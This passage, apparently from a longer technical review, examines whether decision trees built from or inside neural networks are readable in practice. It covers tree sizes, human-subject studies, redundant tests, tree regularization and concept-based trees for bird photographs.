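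Foundation models have also raised the standard since Rudin wrote. In 2019, a readable model that matched boosted trees was as accurate as the best available method on most tables. On TabArena, such a model would now be more than 500 points behind the leaders. That gap cannot be added to the 3.4 points between FERL and a random forest, because the datasets and measures differ. Anyone choosing a model for a particular table can measure the difference directly by training a readable model and a strong unrestricted one on the same splits, with equal tuning effort.

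## Whether people can read the resulting trees

Comparing the accuracy of readable and unreadable models takes for granted that people can read the readable ones. That depends partly on what they want to read. A loan officer may want to understand a single test, such as "debt above 25", or the path that leads one applicant to a prediction. An auditor may need the whole tree, because a single path doesn't show how the bank treats other applicants. One-feature tests help most with single tests, while paths and whole trees can still be far too long:

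| Design | One test | One case's path | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEURN | readable | a list of limits on each feature | unreadable, with up to 268 million cells for 14 features |
| Deep Neural Decision Trees | readable | one interval per feature, if the bins are hard | short list of cut points, but a separate prediction for every leaf |
| GradTree, SYMPOL | readable | at most about ten tests | readable if the tree is small |
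| GRANDE | readable | up to 1,024 paths and their weights | unreadable |
| Logic networks | readable | the rules that apply | readable if there are few rules |
| NeuRules | readable | the list down to the first rule that applies | usually readable |
| Ordinary network, as a tree | a weighted sum of all features | many weighted sums | unreadable |

Marton and colleagues cite the view that people cannot comprehend an explanation with more than three dimensions at once, which would rule out most multi-feature tests. But a one-feature test isn't always clear either. The first test in Marton's small credit-approval tree is "loan status at least 0.5", which makes sense only to someone who knows that 1 stands for an existing loan. The averaged category codes in the GradTree experiments are no clearer, since a reader would need a list of the occupations on each side of a threshold.

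### How large the learned trees are

These are the average sizes of the trees in the GradTree experiments, in nodes:

| Method | Two classes | Several classes |
|---|---|---|
| GradTree | 54 | 86 |
| CART | 67 | 76 |
| Optimal trees, at most four levels | 28 | 29 |
| Genetic trees | 7 | 20 |
| Deep Neural Decision Trees | 887 | 907 |

If the count includes leaves, a tree with 54 nodes has about 27 tests, which fit on a page. Marton and colleagues counted GradTree's nodes after removing the empty branches. Removing these branches can change predictions for new cases, so the bank has to use the same pruned tree that a reader sees.

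SYMPOL's pruning is safer, because it removes only redundant tests, whose answer is already certain. Before pruning, a SYMPOL tree with seven levels has 255 nodes, counting tests and leaves. The sizes below are averages over 25 trials:

| Task | SYMPOL | Imitated tree, up to 5 levels | Imitated tree, up to 8 levels | Hardened soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 39 | 62 | 315 | 14 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 57 | 173 | 17 |
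| Lunar Lander | 55 | 60 | 270 | 20 |
| Mountain Car | 23 | 61 | 312 | 3 |
| Pendulum | 56 | 62 | 388 | 29 |

Marton and colleagues conclude that SYMPOL's trees are small, with a mean of 50.5 nodes compared with 60.3 and 291.6 for the imitated trees. The comparison with the 60.3-node trees is less meaningful than it looks, because they nearly fill the 63 nodes that their five levels allow. The depth limit therefore mostly determines their size, and pruning might have shrunk them too. A small tree is also no use if its policy is poor. The hardened soft tree for Mountain Car has only one test and two leaves, but its policy never learned to get the car out of the valley.

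One of SYMPOL's larger CartPole trees has 59 nodes (29 tests and 30 leaves). Most of its logic is near the top, where it tests the pole's angle and angular velocity. Many of the lower tests concern the cart's position, which the agent doesn't need for a perfect score. A reader can get the main idea from the upper levels, but has to read all 29 tests to be sure the lower ones never do harm. In the DistShift grid world, reading a tree in full revealed a shortcut that wasn't apparent from the reward.

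### Exact trees from ordinary networks

RENTT, a program by Monke and colleagues, extracts trees from ordinary networks, which lack the one-feature restriction. It runs the training data through a trained network and records which units are on for each case. It then builds the tree level by level, with one node for every on-off pattern that occurs, and computes the weighted sum to test at each node. If a new case has an unseen pattern, the program can add a branch for it.

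| Data | Features | Hidden units | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of a number | 1 | 12 | 39 |
| Weighted sum of three numbers | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Wine | 13 | 12 | 68 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 12 | 114 |
| Diabetes, yes or no | 8 | 12 | 169 |
| Car ratings | 6 | 12 | 398 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 96 | 7,638,684 |

A full tree for 12 hidden ReLU units would have 8,191 nodes, so leaving out unused patterns makes the trees much smaller. But their size still reflects the network's internal states more than the difficulty of the problem. The tree for an absolute value has 39 nodes, though the function needs only one test and two formulas, and the tree for a weighted sum, which needs no test, has 48. The forest-cover tree has about 13 nodes for every row in the dataset.

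Node counts also don't show how much harder each node is to read. Some of these trees are about as large as a GradTree, but following one iris through its tree takes up to 12 sums, each with four weights and a constant. Monke and colleagues accept that such trees may be too complex to understand, and instead use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to the linear formula that applies to a case.

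RENTT builds trees quickly, though this has little to do with whether people can read them. Its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact program. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. These estimates come from three small datasets with at most 1,728 rows. Larger datasets could take much longer, because a dataset can't produce more patterns than it has rows.

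### What people do with a tree

Node counts are only a substitute for testing whether people can read the trees. Fewer than 1% of explainable AI papers test their explanations on people, according to the title of a 2025 review by Suh, Hurley and colleagues that Monke and colleagues cite.

Existing tests mostly favour trees over the alternatives. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants used a tree, a decision list or a small neural network to answer five prompts. They rated the tree and the list as more interpretable than the network, and finished faster with them. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants predicted what an agent would do. Those given a tree got on average about 1.1 to 1.3 more questions right than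 those given a description in words. Participants still preferred the descriptions, though those with more computer science experience leaned towards trees.

Readers without technical training can find even a tiny tree off-putting. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), some participants called the tree the most logical kind of explanation, but one compared a two-level tree with only two features to a computer program. Several wanted their own path highlighted and the rest kept in the background. A design such as LEURN, which provides only paths, might be enough for them.

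Larger trees are harder to follow. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) used four-level trees to explain health predictions. It cites earlier clinical research in which more complex rules made people slower and less satisfied. That research counted the number of different features as part of a rule's complexity, so a rule that tests debt three times should be easier to follow than one that tests three different features. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) uses five to nine conditions as a suggested limit of human understanding. In its experiments, allowing CART up to 20 levels instead of four pushed the explanations well past that limit and also lowered accuracy.

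The most informative experiment is Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, because it measured how well people could predict a network's decisions before and after seeing a tree. The 43 participants, recruited at a university and aged between 19 and 30, judged 20 cases in each of three tasks. They predicted whether a person had a high income, whether a house had a high price and whether a patient had heart disease, using four or five features. One group could only read the tree. Another could rewrite it by hand, and a third could also ask the program to improve what they had written. The table gives the share of the network's decisions that each group predicted correctly, first without the tree and then with it:

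| Group | Income | House price | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 67% → 77% | 62% → 62% | 61% → 74% |
| Edit by hand | 81% → 88% | 83% → 90% | 89% → 93% |
| Edit with help | 81% → 92% | 81% → 88% | 84% → 94% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that editing improves understanding, because people remember rules better when they have written them. Editing may instead have made the network easier to predict by bringing it into line with what people already believed. Everyone had first studied a guideline tree fitted to one part of the data, while the network in the read-only group had learned from a different part. The editing group's high scores before they saw the tree are consistent with both explanations.

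The read-only scores are more troubling for anyone who relies on readable trees. Readers got 23% to 38% of the decisions wrong with the tree in front of them. The trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases, so a reader who followed the path correctly every time should have scored close to 97%. One reader objected that more bedrooms lowered the price when logically they should raise it. Such readers may have understood the tests but not believed them, or may not have traced the path at all.

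Chen and colleagues also had to turn trees into networks so that training could improve what people wrote. Each one-feature test becomes two units, one for yes and one for no. The next layer combines the answers along each path with the same kind of And node that neural reasoning networks use, and the output adds up the paths that end in the same class. With hard tests, the network matches the tree exactly. For training, the program replaces each hard step with a sigmoid, so the network only approximates the tree.

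A user can let training move only the thresholds or also reorganise the tree. In the second case, the units may start to mix features, and the program uses CART to fit a new tree to the network's predictions. A penalty discourages changes that would take many edits to undo. With this help, people spent 3.4 minutes editing instead of 7.2. Their networks were right on 70% of cases like those in the original training data, compared with 60% after editing by hand and 79% without any editing. On cases that matched the guideline, their networks were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% after editing by hand and 50% without any editing.

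In an earlier trial with 14 students, help with thresholds was among the most common requests. The students knew that high blood pressure was bad but not what threshold to use. People with this kind of knowledge can judge whether a test has the right direction but can't easily notice a wrong threshold.

### Tests that a prediction does not need

Even a short path can give a misleading reason. Suppose a bank approves everyone with an income above 40. It approves the remaining applicants only if their debt is not above 10:

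| Path | Decision | Tests the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| income above 40 | approve | income |
| income not above 40, debt not above 10 | approve | debt only |
| income not above 40, debt above 10 | reject | both |

An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 follows the middle path. The bank would approve any income with a debt of 5, but a reader might conclude that the low income played some part in the approval.

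*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) finds the same pattern in a textbook tree that tests two features, y and then x, to tell crosses from circles. One of the tree's three paths contains an unnecessary test. Given the paper's results for the other two paths, this must be the test on y, although the paper names x. The paper also lists many other books and surveys whose example trees have the same fault.

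Pruning can't remove the unnecessary test. One group of applicants doesn't need the income test, but without it the bank would reject people with high incomes and high debts. If the tree tests debt first, the debt test is unnecessary for those people instead. Any tree for an "either of two conditions" rule has to test one condition first, so one path will always contain an unnecessary test.

A program can still shorten the explanation after the tree has made its prediction. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) separates the paths of a one-feature tree that give the same prediction as the case from those that give a different one. The program can drop a test if the remaining tests still contradict every path with a different prediction. With one-feature tests, checking this only requires comparing the limits on each feature. In the example, "debt not above 10" contradicts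 the only path that ends in rejection, so it is enough by itself. If the leaves held probabilities instead of decisions, the income test might still change the probability, and dropping it would lose information.

Some tests are unnecessary because of what the features mean. In the grid worlds, a square can't contain both a wall and lava, so once a tree has found a wall in a square, testing it for lava has only one possible answer. Comparing thresholds does not reveal these unnecessary tests. Marton and colleagues left the grid-world trees out of their size counts because pruning them would need extra rules.

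### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Instead of building one-feature tests into a network, one can train an ordinary network to behave as if it had them. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × average path length.

The path length is the average number of tests a case goes through in a one-feature tree fitted to imitate the network. If λ is 0.01, a network whose tree averages six tests per case has a penalty of 0.06, and one whose tree averages three has a penalty of 0.03. The simpler network then has the lower total loss as long as its prediction error is less than 0.03 higher. The fitted tree changes in jumps when the weights change, so the penalty has no useful gradient. A small second model therefore learns to estimate the path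 length from the weights, and training follows the gradient of that estimate.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on speech recognition and on medical data about sepsis and HIV. They report that its networks were easier for people to follow than those trained with L1 or L2 penalties, with no loss of predictive power. Where one small tree can't imitate the network everywhere, they fit separate trees for groups that experts defined in advance, such as different kinds of intensive-care patient.

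A tree with shorter paths is not always a better explanation. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019), which uses a different penalty for the same purpose, shows two trees for a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. One has an average path length of 1 and tests only whether the mushroom has no odour. The other has an average path length of 6.1 and also shows how other features combine. The paper describes the longer tree as more informative about the network, without asking readers.

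The tree only approximates the network, which still mixes features freely and makes the actual predictions, so the two can disagree. If they agree on 97% of cases, three people in every hundred get a different decision from the one their path leads to, and they can't tell this from the path. Wu and colleagues also found that stand-alone trees were noticeably less accurate than their networks, so replacing the network with a small tree is likely to reduce accuracy. In LEURN or GradTree, by contrast, the tests a person reads are the ones that produce the prediction.

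### Pixels and named concepts

A tree is only as readable as its features. Single pixels are hard to interpret because the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and the sky in the next, so another model first has to turn the pixels into named features.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) does this for photographs of birds from 200 species. A neural network estimates 112 concepts that a person can recognise in a bird, and a decision tree tests those concepts one at a time. The tree has up to eight levels, because seven would allow only 128 leaves, too few for 200 species. Some leaves name no species and instead pass the photograph to an unrestricted network that works from the pixels.

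To choose those leaves, the program first grows a CART tree and then compares errors in each leaf. Suppose 100 training photographs reach a leaf, the leaf's most common species is wrong for 30 of them, and the unrestricted network is wrong for 15. The program adds a penalty of λ for each photograph passed to the network. With λ at 0.1, the network's total is 15 + 10 = 25, which is below the tree's 30, so the program passes the photographs on. With λ at 0.2, the total is 35, so the program uses the tree's answer. Schwartz and colleagues also tried two methods that account for the network while building the tree, but on 15 ordinary tables the average results differed by only 0.6 points.

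On the birds, the combined model was as accurate as a standard concept model, which uses a network with about 60,000 parameters to predict species from concepts. The combined model's tree classified 57% of the photographs. For the other 43%, a reader can see which concepts led the tree to pass the photograph to the unrestricted network, but not why that network predicted a particular species. On the 15 tables, requiring the tree to classify at least three quarters of cases instead of one quarter lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.1% with the most thorough search.

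When the tree does answer, it gives the same species for any two photographs with the same concept results on its path. The reader still has to trust the network that detected those concepts. If that network reports a yellow breast on a bird without one, the path correctly shows how the tree reached a wrong answer. A detector that was right 95% of the time on each concept, with independent errors, would get all eight concepts on a path right for only 66% of photographs.

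The detector may also respond to something other than the named concept, such as the foliage where yellow-breasted birds tend to sit. The tree in this experiment uses yes-or-no concepts, which helps a little, because a graded score for "yellow breast" could carry extra information about the species that is unrelated to breast colour. Readers can check many of the answers by looking at the bird, but that won't show them what the detector responded to.
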